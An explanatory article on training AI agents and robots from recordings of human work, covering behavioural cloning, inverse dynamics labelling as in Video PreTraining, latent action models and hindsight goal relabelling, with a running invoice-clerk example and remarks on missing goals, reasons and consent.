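# Training AI agents on recordings of human work: surveillance footage, medical records and online video

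## What is missing from a recording of someone at work?

Software agents and robots can learn to do a job from recordings of people doing it, such as online videos, traffic camera footage, hospital records, or logs of an office worker's keystrokes and mouse clicks. This is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learning system learns a task from examples of someone else's behaviour. Conventional imitation learning needs both the situations a demonstrator was in and the actions the demonstrator took, according to *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019). Someone who guides a robot's arm by hand supplies both, since the robot can log its own joint angles and torques. Recordings of ordinary work rarely contain this much. Many lack the actions, and few include any explanation of what the person was trying to do or why.

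A clerk in an accounts department might spend about fifteen seconds opening a supplier's invoice, correcting the total from 1,250 to 1,520 and saving it. What a machine can learn from this depends on which records of the correction are kept.

### Imitation as prediction

An agent acts by following a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy more exactly as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of each possible action aₜ given a task g and the history hₜ, which is everything the agent has observed and done up to moment t. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of observations, together with the actions if they are known. An action label records what the person did at a given moment, such as a key press, a hand movement or a drug dose.

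The simplest way to get a policy out of labelled trajectories is behavioural cloning, which trains the network to predict the action the recorded person took in each situation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the objective by asking how probable the recorded actions would be if the policy had been choosing them. If we treat the recorded moments as independent of one another (they are not, but the simplification makes the problem tractable), the answer is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each recorded action. Long products of small numbers are awkward to compute. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best policy where it was, so training looks for the network parameters θ that achieve

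max over θ of Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ, g, θ)

where the sum runs over every recorded moment. Maximising this is the same as minimising a penalty of −log π at each moment. Suppose the clerk has typed the new total and is about to save. A policy that gives "save" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1 there, and a policy that gives it 0.01 incurs about 4.6.

Every term in the sum needs an action label, aₜ, so behavioural cloning cannot learn from a video with no record of the inputs. The formula also contains no measure of whether an action was good, so if the clerk mistypes the total, the policy learns to mistype it. Santana notes that the method assumes the expert acted optimally, and Zhu adds that it has no explicit mechanism for improving on the behaviour it copies.

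### Passive, staged and paid-for recordings

Passive data are recordings of behaviour that would have happened anyway. In *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild*, Behbahani, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018) trained models of road users on footage from a traffic camera that was already there for another purpose. Most earlier work had relied on demonstrations produced in laboratories or captured with specially installed sensors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023) use the term more narrowly, for data that contain observations but neither actions nor rewards. On the broader definition, a log of a clerk's ordinary keystrokes is also passive, even though it records actions.

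In a staged demonstration, a person performs a task so that a machine can learn it. The person often controls the robot or simulated character directly with a joystick or keyboard, which provides an action label at every step.

Paid recording falls between the two. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to play the video game Minecraft while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. The contractors played as they normally would, but they did so because the researchers wanted data. The recordings in *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) are closer to staged ones. The team recruited people through crowd-sourcing platforms and annotation companies to record 22,625 computer tasks on their own machines, working from a list of about 200 applications and websites. Each recording came with a written instruction stating its overall goal.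 The team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five, so it would probably have rejected the clerk's correction (click, type, save).

It is hard to tell whether people behave the same way when they are paid as when they are not. As Baker and colleagues trained a model on web video, its prediction error on that video kept falling, but its error on the contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the data. The team could not say whether the contractors played differently from people who post videos or their footage looked different.

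Developers want passive data mainly because there is so much of it. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the field's basic tension as between abundant video without actions and scarce records of robot actions. Computer use has a similar imbalance. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings, 275 times the 40,000 hours that contractors had labelled. Cost explains much of the difference. Paying people to demonstrate is expensive and yields limited datasets, as Behbahani and colleagues argue for road users. Demonstrations are even harder to collect for robots, because each one requires a physical machine, an operator and a prepared scene.

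Passive data also capture work as people actually do it, including tasks that nobody would think to list. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* that most everyday computer work is never documented and that the skill in it stays tacit. But as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, the people in the recordings often have different bodies, goals and circumstances from the agent learning from them.

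### The invoice on video

Suppose first that we have only a video of the clerk's screen. The total changes from 1,250 to 1,520, and then a message confirms that the invoice has been saved. A learner can infer from this that somebody edited the total, most likely by typing digits. Standard Intelligence makes the general point that if a "K" appears on the screen, somebody probably pressed the K key. Inverse dynamics models, which infer an action from what the screen showed before and after it, rely on this regularity.

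Other inputs, such as a copy command, change nothing visible when they happen. If 1,520 appeared all at once, the clerk probably copied it earlier and then pasted it, and the learner can place the copy command only by looking back from the paste. Clicking the save button may also look exactly the same as using the keyboard shortcut.

Online video sometimes carries hints of purpose. Baker and colleagues found their footage with search terms such as "minecraft survival for beginners", so the words around a video roughly indicate what kind of activity it contains. Narration can also help, but developers do not rely on it heavily. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), a project that trains computer-use agents on unlabelled video, uses a language model to write a first-person thought for each step, with instructions to treat speech as "a weak hint for why" and to prefer the picture where the two conflict.

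If a camera on the office ceiling replaces the screen recording, the footage shows a person at a desk whose hands move for a few seconds. The invoice is illegible, and a learner could infer little beyond "typing". A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does, but a fixed camera records what an onlooker observes. Behbahani and colleagues had to reconstruct the missing viewpoint for traffic at a Dutch roundabout. They tracked each vehicle, projected the tracks onto a satellite image, and used a simulator to work out what each road user would have had around it. This is feasible for cars, because their positions and speeds capture most of the relevant information, but much less so for someone reading a document. Torabi and colleagues list viewpoint as one of two standing problems in learning from raw video, along with the mismatch between a human body and a robot's.

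Egocentric video, recorded by a camera worn on the head or chest, largely solves the viewpoint problem for manual work. It shows hands and objects at close range and the order in which things happen. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, stress that this video contains no robot commands, and that images alone cannot fully determine the forces and contacts involved. For example, a video of a hand tightening a jar lid does not show how hard the hand gripped.

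### The invoice as an input log

Suppose instead that monitoring software logged the clerk's inputs: a click at a pair of screen coordinates, a select-all shortcut, the keys 1, 5, 2 and 0, and the save shortcut. Businesses have collected such logs for years to automate clerical routines. *Discovering executable routine specifications from user interaction logs* (2021) describes typical entries as selecting a spreadsheet cell or editing a field in a form.

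A log of clicks gives exact action labels, and if it includes screenshots, it can be used for behavioural cloning. Without screenshots, the coordinates do not show what the person clicked on. Even with them, as Jiang and colleagues observe, a raw click does not show what the person intended.

A log also doesn't mark where one job ends and the next begins. The clerk may have answered an email about holiday dates halfway through the correction. In *Identifying candidate routines for Robotic Process Automation from unsegmented UI logs* (2020), software given a log of two clerical tasks sometimes failed to separate the end of one from the start of the other, and so reported 50 segments instead of 100. Current language models do far better. Jiang and colleagues' system sorted mixed activity by task with an agreement score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect, although the team had made the test sessions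 by cutting up and shuffling recordings of single tasks.

Even if we know that the keystrokes belong together, we still don't know what they were for. The clerk may have been matching the invoice to a purchase order, undoing a colleague's typing error, or adding a delivery charge. All three produce the same log, but they call for different behaviour on the next invoice. The log also doesn't show which alternatives the clerk considered and rejected, such as ringing the supplier.

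### The invoice with a stated goal

If the log included the sentence "Make the invoice agree with the purchase order," the learner would have a value for g. It could then connect the new total to a figure in another document, disregard the email about holidays, and try the same procedure on an invoice with quite different numbers. Recordings seldom include goals like this, so developers have to pay for them, infer them, or assign them afterwards. Hindsight relabelling, for instance, treats whatever the person achieved as their goal.

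The learner still does not know why the clerk trusted the purchase order over the invoice. The warehouse may have confirmed the delivery by phone, or company rules may let clerks correct small differences but require them to send large ones to a manager. An agent that has learned the goal without these reasons will change an accurate invoice to match an outdated order, whatever the amount.

The OpenCUA results suggest that the gap matters in practice. The recordings included screens, inputs and stated goals, yet a model trained directly on them completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. The team then had a language model write out step-by-step reasoning for every action, and the largest model trained with the final method reached 45.0% on a revised version of the benchmark. Model size and the mix of training data also changed, but the team's own tests indicate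 that the added reasoning accounts for a good part of the gain. That reasoning is a reconstruction, because nobody asked the annotators what they had been thinking.

Medical records have the same gap, in a setting where it can do more harm. They usually show the drug, the dose and what happened to the patient, but often not why the drug was prescribed. Moccia, Arvinte and colleagues (2025), in *Documentation of antimicrobial indication and duration in electronic health records*, reviewed 136 antimicrobial prescriptions at a rehabilitation hospital in Ontario. Only 50 of them (37%) included an indication, meaning the condition the drug was supposed to treat. The ordering system had a field for it, but prescribers could leave it blank. This was one small hospital with a new computer system, but Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing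 within electronic prescribing systems*, report that prescribers do not routinely record indications for medicines generally, although numerous authorities recommend it. Their review also found that schemes to encourage the practice were less successful at getting prescribers to enter accurate information, so a recorded indication is not always the true reason for the prescription.

Some reasons are recorded in free-text notes. Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026) say in *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* that such notes are often the only place to find out why a patient stopped taking a drug. *Extracting TNFi switching reasons and trajectories from real-world data* used the language model GPT-4 to read the notes behind 3,104 switches between drugs in one immune-suppressing family. The model scored 0.83 out of 1 at identifying the reason,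 and it attributed 10.8% of the switches to insurance or cost. The structured part of the record shows only that one drug stopped and another started, so a policy trained to imitate that data would copy an insurer's decision as if a doctor had made it.

Medical records can also be incomplete. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* trained a steroid-dosing policy on intensive-care data, and lists clinician judgement and earlier treatment history among the things its records may not fully capture.

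| Recording | What it shows | Actions | Goals | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online screen video | The screen, sometimes with narration | Missing, often inferable | Sometimes hinted at in titles or speech | Rare |
| Fixed camera | People and vehicles from outside | Only visible movement | Missing | Missing |
| Worn camera | Hands and objects at close range | Motion but not force | Seldom stated | Missing |
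| Input log | Keys and clicks, sometimes screenshots | Exact | Seldom stated | Missing |
| Medical record | Measurements, treatments, outcomes | Mostly recorded | Often only implied | Patchy, often in free text |
| Paid recording (OpenCUA) | Screen and inputs | Exact | Stated | Added later by a model |

The consent of the people recorded may also be missing. OpenCUA's annotators signed consent forms, but the drivers on the Dutch roundabout were just driving. A clerk who knows that the employer logs keystrokes for security has not agreed to train a system that corrects invoices. A developer can try to reconstruct missing actions, goals and even reasons from the data, with varying accuracy, but no model can tell from the pixels or keystrokes whether the clerk agreed.

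## How can an agent learn from video which actions were taken?

Most actions leave a visible trace, which makes them easier to recover from a video than goals or reasons. Researchers recover them in two main ways. They can train an inverse dynamics model on a small set of recordings with known actions, then use it to infer the actions in a much larger set without labels. They can also train a network to learn its own codes, called latent actions, for what changed between two frames, and afterwards work out which real control each code corresponds to. With either method, the agent then learns by behavioural cloning.

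### Labelling video with an inverse dynamics model

To build an inverse dynamics model, developers need some recordings in which software has logged every input. They train a network to estimate p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), the probability of each action at moment t given the whole clip, including the frames after t. The training loss is the same as in behavioural cloning. The developers then run the network on unlabelled video and use its predictions as action labels to train a policy by behavioural cloning. The policy receives only the frames up to oₜ, because later frames don't exist yet when an agent has to act.

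Those later frames make it much easier to label an action than to predict one. Suppose the clerk's screen shows an invoice with a total of 1,250. A policy has to predict what the clerk will do next, which could be to correct the total, open another invoice or go to lunch. An inverse dynamics model also has the frames from two seconds later, in which the total is 1,520, so it only has to infer which actions changed the total. Predicting the next action requires inferring what the person wants and how they will go about it, as OpenAI explains in its account of the Minecraft project.

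Baker and colleagues add that an environment's response to inputs is usually far simpler than the range of things people do in it, so a network should need less data to learn the response. Their measurements support this, since the inverse dynamics model was about 100 times more data-efficient than behavioural cloning trained on the same contractor recordings.

### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

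Video PreTraining was the first to apply this method to a very large and messy collection of online video. Contractors supplied 1,962 hours of labelled play. On contractor recordings held back from training, the inverse dynamics model predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

The team searched the web and found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, much of it unsuitable. Some videos had the player's face or a channel logo over the picture, and others came from games consoles or from a different game mode. Contractors sorted 8,800 still images into clean and unclean, and a filter trained on those images cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. The team labelled these with the inverse dynamics model and used the labelled video to train a policy with half a billion parameters. Training took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

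The policy had to play as people do, with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions a second. This makes learning by trial and error very hard. An agent already facing a tree must choose "attack" 60 times in a row to get one log. The team estimated that an agent acting at random would do this about once in 2⁶⁰ attempts.

The policy learned from labelled video alone to cut down trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table, a sequence that takes a proficient player about 50 seconds. It also swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. But it did these things unreliably, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, against 5.44 for the contractors. A further round of cloning, on recordings of contractors building a house in ten minutes, produced 213 times as many crafting tables and the first stone tools.

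The team then used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. They rewarded the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and gave it ten minutes, though a proficient player usually needs more than 20 to make the pickaxe. An agent that started from a random network received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the video-trained policy learned to make furnaces but didn't get as far as smelting iron.

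The best agent had an extra round of cloning on videos of the early game before it began to practise. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The corresponding rates for human players with the same objective were 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent's result also depended on a penalty for straying too far from the original policy. Without it, the agent lost skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before it reached the stage where they were useful.

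The video gave the agent skills that it would almost never have found by chance, but the team's reward determined which of them it used.

The labels did not have to be especially good. The team trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play, used each to label the same set of early-game videos, and cloned a policy from each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing unless the labelling model was trained on at least 10 hours of data, and made crafting tables only with 50 or more. Going beyond 100 hours brought little or no further gain. Baker and colleagues estimate that the contractor data they needed cost about $2,000, and that recording labelled play on the scale of the web collection would have cost millions. Several later computer-use systems, including VideoAgentTrek, Watch and Learn and FDM-1, use the same method.

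However, Minecraft suits this method unusually well. The contractors and most of the people in the filtered videos played the same game with the same kinds of input, so a model trained on the contractors' recordings could label the actions in the videos. The movements of someone cooking on video don't correspond to a robot's controls in this way.

### Letting a network invent the action labels

Latent action models postpone the need for labels. The current approach goes back to LAPO, short for Latent Action Policies, which Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act Without Actions*, trained on video with no action labels. It has three parts:

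zₜ = I(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, oₜ₊₁) (inverse model)

z̄ₜ = the entry nearest to zₜ in a codebook {c₁, …, c_m} (bottleneck)

ôₜ₊₁ = F(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, z̄ₜ) (forward model)

The inverse model I takes a few past frames and the next one and produces a list of numbers, zₜ. The bottleneck replaces zₜ with the closest entry in a limited codebook. The forward model F predicts the next frame from the past frames and this code. Training adjusts all three parts together to minimise the prediction error ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖².

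The bottleneck limits zₜ to a short code. Without it, the inverse model could copy the whole next frame into zₜ and the forward model could copy it out again, which would reduce the error to zero but make the code useless. The forward model already has the past frames, so the best short code describes only what is new. In a predictable video game, the shortest description of what is new is usually the button the player pressed.

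The developers then run the inverse model over the video and train a policy π̃ to predict the resulting codes by minimising ‖π̃(oₜ) − zₜ‖². Because the policy outputs codes rather than controls, they also need a few moments of play with known actions. They compute the code for each of these moments and train a small decoder, d, to turn codes into controls. If one code repeatedly appears where the labelled player pressed "right", the decoder learns to map it to "right", and every appearance of that code in the unlabelled video can then serve as an example of pressing "right". The finished agent acts by computing d(π̃(oₜ)).

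Schmidt and Jiang tested this on 16 simple video games, with about eight million frames recorded from an expert software agent. They tried two ways of connecting the codes to real controls:

- With fewer than 256 labelled moments, the decoded policy matched an agent that had learned from scratch through four million steps of reinforcement learning. Further labels eventually stopped helping, probably because one code can stand for different actions in different situations and the decoder had only the code to go on.
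- When the policy could practise in the game and collect rewards, it reached the expert's level within four million steps. An agent starting from scratch got to 44% of that level in the same time.

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is a much larger demonstration that used 30,000 hours of online video of two-dimensional platform games. The team mainly wanted to generate playable worlds, in which the forward model produces each new frame in response to the player's choice of code. They allowed only eight codes, so the message from one frame to the next could carry at most three bits. Players don't know at first what each code does, but its effect stays the same from scene to scene, and the team compares the experience to learning the buttons on a new controller.

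They also tested whether the codes could be used to train an agent. They used the model to label expert videos of CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly absent from its training data, and then trained an agent to imitate the codes. With 200 expert samples to link codes to controls, the agent completed as many levels as one trained on the true actions. The link between codes and controls did not depend on what was on the screen, so each code must have meant much the same thing throughout the game.

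### Passers-by, camera shake and other distractions

The training objective doesn't refer to actions. The forward model has to predict the next frame, so the code will describe whatever helps it do that. In a platform game, most movement results from the player's button presses, but real footage also contains a lot of movement unrelated to the actions we want to learn. Suppose a camera films a worker packing boxes while a colleague walks past. If the colleague's movement changes ten times as many pixels as the worker's hands do, a short code can reduce the error more by describing the colleague. Camera shake is worse because it can change every pixel at once.

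Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much distractors harm LAPO in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. They recorded 5,000 runs of each of four simulated bodies, such as a walker and a humanoid, then put moving video behind them, shook the camera and varied the body's colour. LAPO trained on this footage did worse than cloning from a small number of labelled runs with no video pretraining. The team argues that the bottleneck, which is meant to discard everything except the action, may discard the action instead when background motion explains more of the picture.

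The modified model, LAOM, therefore drops the codebook and widens the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. It also compares frames up to ten steps apart and predicts visual features instead of pixels. The resulting codes were eight times better on a linear probe, which tests how well a weighted sum of the code's numbers can reproduce the true action. But the agents' scores only doubled, and were still just slightly above those of plain cloning from the few available labels. A code this wide contains the action, but it also contains the background, so the policy has to predict both.

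Using the labels earlier helped most. Developers already need a few labelled runs for the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues also used theirs while the codes were forming, by requiring the code to predict the true action wherever it was known. With labels for 2.5% of the data, this raised performance 4.2-fold on average. The agents reached 44% of the score that cloning achieves when every action has a label.

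In the same experiments, an ordinary inverse dynamics model was less accurate on new backgrounds than the supervised latent action model trained with the same small set of labels. The inverse dynamics model had learned to ignore the backgrounds in its labelled examples almost completely, but those examples were its only training data.

When the team pretrained the supervised model on three of the simulated bodies and then moved it to the fourth, it did no better than cloning from scratch on that body's labels. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train robots on videos of people.

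### What the 2026 models gained

Three papers from late 2026 address different parts of the problem: what the model records about each frame, how the codes and the policy are trained, and what counts as a good code.

In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) first measured how much of the background gets into the codes. A linear probe on LAPO's codes recovered up to 79% of the variance in the pattern of background change. When they froze the body and the background in turn, background motion accounted for 40% of the response in LAOM's codes.

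Agent-State LAM addresses this by compressing each frame into a short vector meant to describe only the agent's physical state, such as the pose of a robot's arm. Both the inverse and the forward model then work with these vectors. Compression alone is not enough, because a vector that described only a motionless wall would be easy to predict. Agent-State LAM therefore adds a second training task, in which the model must match each vector to the frame it came from, among other frames from a moment earlier or later. The wall and the robot's colour are the same in all of these frames, so the model has to use something that changes, such as the arm's pose, to tell them apart. On one of the four bodies, the hopper, removing either the short vector or the matching task left the codes less accurate than LAOM's.

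With both in place, the background's share of the response fell from 40% to 9%. The error in recovering the true actions fell by 57–61% on three of the bodies and by 23% on the humanoid. The scores of agents trained on the codes, with a decoder that had all the action labels, were as follows (higher is better):

| Simulated body | LAOM | LAOM trained with 128,000 action labels | Agent-State LAM |
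|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Cheetah | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Walker | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Agent-State LAM learned its codes without action labels, yet it roughly matched or beat a version of LAOM that used them. This weakens the conclusion in the title of Nikulin and colleagues' paper, at least for this benchmark. A well-chosen description of the frame can provide much of the benefit of labels, although Xie and colleagues' method relies on a vision network already trained on other images. Training the decoder still requires labels, and with only 32 labelled runs, the agents' scores dropped to 0.37, 0.67, 0.36 and 0.06.

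On six sets of video of real robots, the approach recovered the movement of the robot's hand more accurately than UniVLA, an existing latent action model that the team had fine-tuned on the same data. On the Bridge set, the error in UniVLA's discrete codes fell from 0.75 to 0.50, and training with the true actions reduced it to 0.28. Wrist rotation and gripper commands were still hard to recover, probably because they change the picture so little.

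Another weakness is that most systems settle the codes before training the policy, so nothing ensures that the codes suit it. The policy has only the current frame, so a useful code has to be predictable from that frame, and it also has to be easy to translate into motor commands. *ELA* (Hsu and Stone, 2026) trains the latent action model, the policy and the decoder together to get both properties. Simply adding up the three objectives makes the codes collapse into ones that are easy to predict but contain little information about the action. *ELA* avoids this by updating the latent action model and the policy in turn, and by tying both to the features of a fixed vision network.

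In simulation, Hsu and Stone used 50 robot demonstrations for each of ten tabletop tasks, and only five of the 50 had action labels. ELA raised the success rate of one standard policy from 31% to 54% and of another from 19% to 59%. They then tested five household tasks on a real robot arm, using ten labelled robot demonstrations and 40 videos of people for each task. A policy trained only on the robot demonstrations succeeded 48% of the time, while ELA succeeded 70% of the time.

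The extra video doesn't fully explain the improvement, since another method that learned from the same human and robot videos reached only 38%. Scale didn't help much either, as three published latent action models, each pretrained on more than a million recordings, scored between 8% and 27%. But when opening an oven door, ELA succeeded in 30% of 20 trials and the ordinary policy in 35%. Hsu and Stone attribute this to the precise, continuous control the task requires, which their model could not extract from typical human videos.

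Fu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Is Not Acting*, question whether models should be trained to reproduce the next frame. Among the models they compared, the one that did this most accurately did not have the best codes, and robots planned less successfully with it. They give two reasons. A code can make the prediction more accurate by recording irrelevant details of appearance, and a forward model can often predict the next frame well from the current one, making little use of the code.

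ACT-LAM has one component that searches the picture for action-related changes and another that feeds the code into the forward model repeatedly to make it harder to ignore. After fine-tuning on labelled robot data, ACT-LAM reached 49.0% of the success rate that a perfect simulator would allow on six planning tasks, against 41.4% for the previous best model, DiLA. Most of the gain came from pushing buttons. Success with a green button rose from 36% to 65%, while success at opening a slide fell from 15% to 11%. ACT-LAM also predicted the next step better than DiLA but was worse 15 steps ahead, although DiLA had extra training for long predictions.

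The gains of these three models can't be compared directly, because each team used its own tests and baselines. The tests were also fairly controlled, with simulated bodies, laboratory robots and short household tasks. None measured how well a model recovers actions from footage of people doing an ordinary job, where the camera may be badly placed and several people may be moving at once.

### Actions without purposes

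A model can recover every action in a video without identifying what the actions were for. *AMPLIFY* (Collins, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats these two problems separately. It tracks a grid of 400 points through each video instead of predicting whole images, which avoids much of the background problem. One network learns from video how the points should move during a task, and another learns from robot data which commands produce a given movement.

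Adding videos of people improved the robot's performance 1.4-fold on average. Adding robot video without action labels helped less consistently when labelled demonstrations were plentiful. It raised success from 64% to 93% on one group of simulated tasks but lowered it from 83% to 73% on another. Only the network that predicts the movement, not the one that chooses the commands, receives the goal. The goal is a written description of the task that comes with the video, and most recordings of ordinary work have no such description.

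Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the main models in Video PreTraining also could not be asked to do a particular task. In early experiments they also trained on the words spoken in the videos, but this gave them only weak control over the agent. Otherwise, they had to steer it by training it to imitate a narrower set of recordings or by writing a reward function.

Even a perfect inverse dynamics model would recover only the input log from the video of the clerk's screen, and the log would not show why the clerk changed the total.

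## How can goals be assigned to behaviour nobody labelled?

A policy trained on the clerk's input log can imitate the clerk but cannot take instructions. To take instructions, it must be goal-conditioned, meaning that it receives a goal g along with the current observation. Training such a policy requires a value of g for every example, and attaching these values to recorded behaviour is called goal-labelling. OpenCUA's recordings came with stated goals, but for a log from three years ago or a video posted by a stranger, there is usually nobody to ask what the goal was.

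### Treating what happened as what was wanted

The cheapest solution is hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the person later reached as the goal of the earlier actions. A state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, which for the clerk is roughly what the screen shows. For each moment t and each later moment k, the developers store

(sₜ, g = sₖ, aₜ)

that is, the state at t, the state at k as the goal, and the action at t. They then train the policy to maximise

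Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₖ)

over all the stored examples. This is ordinary behavioural cloning, with later states filling the empty slot for the goal.

Suppose the clerk takes four actions, counting the typing of 1,520 as one. The log then contains five states, one before the first action and one after each action. Every action is paired with every state that follows it.

| Action | Later states that serve as goals | Examples |
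|---|---|---|
| Click on the total | Cursor in the field; total highlighted; total reads 1,520; invoice saved | 4 |
| Select all | Total highlighted; total reads 1,520; invoice saved | 3 |
| Type 1,520 | Total reads 1,520; invoice saved | 2 |
| Save | Invoice saved | 1 |

Four actions therefore yield ten training examples, and n actions yield n(n + 1)/2. A log of 2,000 actions would yield about two million.

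Nobody would pursue some of these goals, such as having a total highlighted, for their own sake. The label is still accurate, because it means only that clicking and then pressing select-all led from one screen to the other, whatever the clerk had in mind. It can also be useful for training, since an agent may need to highlight a total as a step in a larger task.

The method relies on an observation in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) that any trajectory successfully demonstrates how to reach the state it ended in. This holds only if success means ending in the goal state, however indirect the route. A clerk who opens two wrong invoices before saving the right one has demonstrated a way to save it, but not a quick way. The 2019 method also gives the policy the number of steps remaining, k − t, so that it can distinguish a slow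 route from a direct one.

### From failed attempts to human play

Kaelbling showed in 1993 that a step taken in pursuit of one goal can also teach an agent about any other goal, if the agent can work out what reward the step would have earned under that goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) made the idea popular with *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

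Hindsight Experience Replay stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the state the agent reached as the goal. In a toy problem, the agent must turn one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time, with no reward for getting closer. A 40-digit string has about a trillion possible values, so an agent that flips digits at random will practically never hit the target. The agent solved strings of up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The same technique taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and the trained policies also worked on a physical arm.

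Hindsight replay is still reinforcement learning, because the agent calculates rewards and estimates the value of its actions. Goal-conditioned supervised learning, the 2019 method, drops both steps. The agent clones its own relabelled attempts, makes new attempts with the improved policy and repeats. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues proved that the best clone of the relabelled data is also the best policy for reaching goals when the data cover every possibility and, crucially, each action always has the same result.

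All of these agents learned from their own failures. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) applied relabelling to recordings of people remotely controlling a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. The operators had no assigned tasks and did whatever they were curious about. They were there to produce data, so the recordings were not passive, but like passive data they had no task labels and no marked boundaries between activities.

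The team cut the recordings into random windows, averaging about a second, and treated the last state in each window as the goal. People reach the same result in different ways, however. An operator can place a ball in a cup, toss it in or bounce it in, and a policy that averages the three may do none of them. The team therefore trained two extra networks. One compresses a whole window into a short code for the plan the operator followed. The other receives only the first and last states and learns to propose plans that the first network would have found. The policy takes the current state, the goal and one plan as input. When the agent is working, the rest of the window hasn't happened yet, so the agent uses plans from the second network and picks a new one about once a second.

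For comparison, the team collected 100 expert demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, about 90 minutes in all, and trained a separate policy to imitate the demonstrations of each task. These single-task policies succeeded 70.3% of the time on average. One policy trained on about seven hours of unlabelled play succeeded 85.5% of the time across the tasks, and another trained on 30 minutes of play reached 71.8%. Play probably helped because it was more varied. For the same recording time, it covered 4.2 times as much of what can be done at the desk as the demonstrations did. Policies trained on play also tried again after failing, which the single-task policies did not.

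The figures come from models that received the exact position of every object instead of a camera image, and the team tested them at the same desk where the play took place. Lynch and colleagues also assume that operators picture a result and then act to bring it about. This is plausible for someone exploring a desk full of buttons, but less so for an office worker scrolling through email while on the phone. *DreamFormer* (2026), on robots that follow written instructions, still describes the ambiguity about plans as a problem with unstructured recordings.

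Relabelling can help even when the recorded people's goals are known. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that relabelling expert demonstrations to get more examples from them improved ordinary goal-conditioned cloning.

### Captions

A policy that takes states as goals is awkward to instruct because the user has to supply a picture of the finished result. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, point out that many states count as having washed the dishes, and that one state may satisfy several goals. A stored state is also no use as a goal if the agent will never see the same scene twice. In an accounts department, for example, the next invoice will have a different supplier and total.

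A written goal can cover all of these cases. People can caption recordings by hand, but this is slow, so developers increasingly use vision-language models, which take both images and text, to write the captions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several such systems. DIAL and SPRINT relabel existing robot recordings, CAST adds instructions for things the robot could have done but didn't, and SOAR has a model propose tasks for a robot and judge whether it succeeded. These projects mainly aim to widen the range of instructions a robot can follow. The 2026 paper instead uses captions to help a robot learn tasks it cannot yet do. When the robot fails, the system relabels the attempt with a task the robot did accomplish and trains on that, so that the progress carries over to the original task.

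A caption can describe the route as well as the destination. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), a model writes detailed instructions for a path an agent has already taken, and a separate step checks whether the instructions match the path.

Captions have the same limitation as states, though, because the model still has only a recording of what happened. From the video of the clerk's screen, it might write "Change the total to 1,520 and save the invoice". That is accurate but useless as an instruction for the next invoice. The model would have to guess the clerk's purpose to write "Make the invoice agree with the purchase order".

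### Checkpoints from a stranger's video

Developers can take a series of intermediate goals from a recording instead of one final goal. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) did this for three Atari games that most learning agents had failed at. In one of them, *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player needs about 100 correct steps to earn the first points, so an agent acting at random almost never earns any.

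The videos differed in size, colour and overlaid text, so the team could not compare their frames directly with the agent's screen. They trained a network to estimate how far apart in time two frames of a video were, and how far apart a frame and a snippet of sound were. This required the network to represent what was happening in the game, such as the player's position and items, and ignore the colours. For each game, the team trained the network on three videos and used one video as the demonstration, with a checkpoint every 16 frames. The agent earned a reward of 0.5 whenever its screen matched either of the next two checkpoints.

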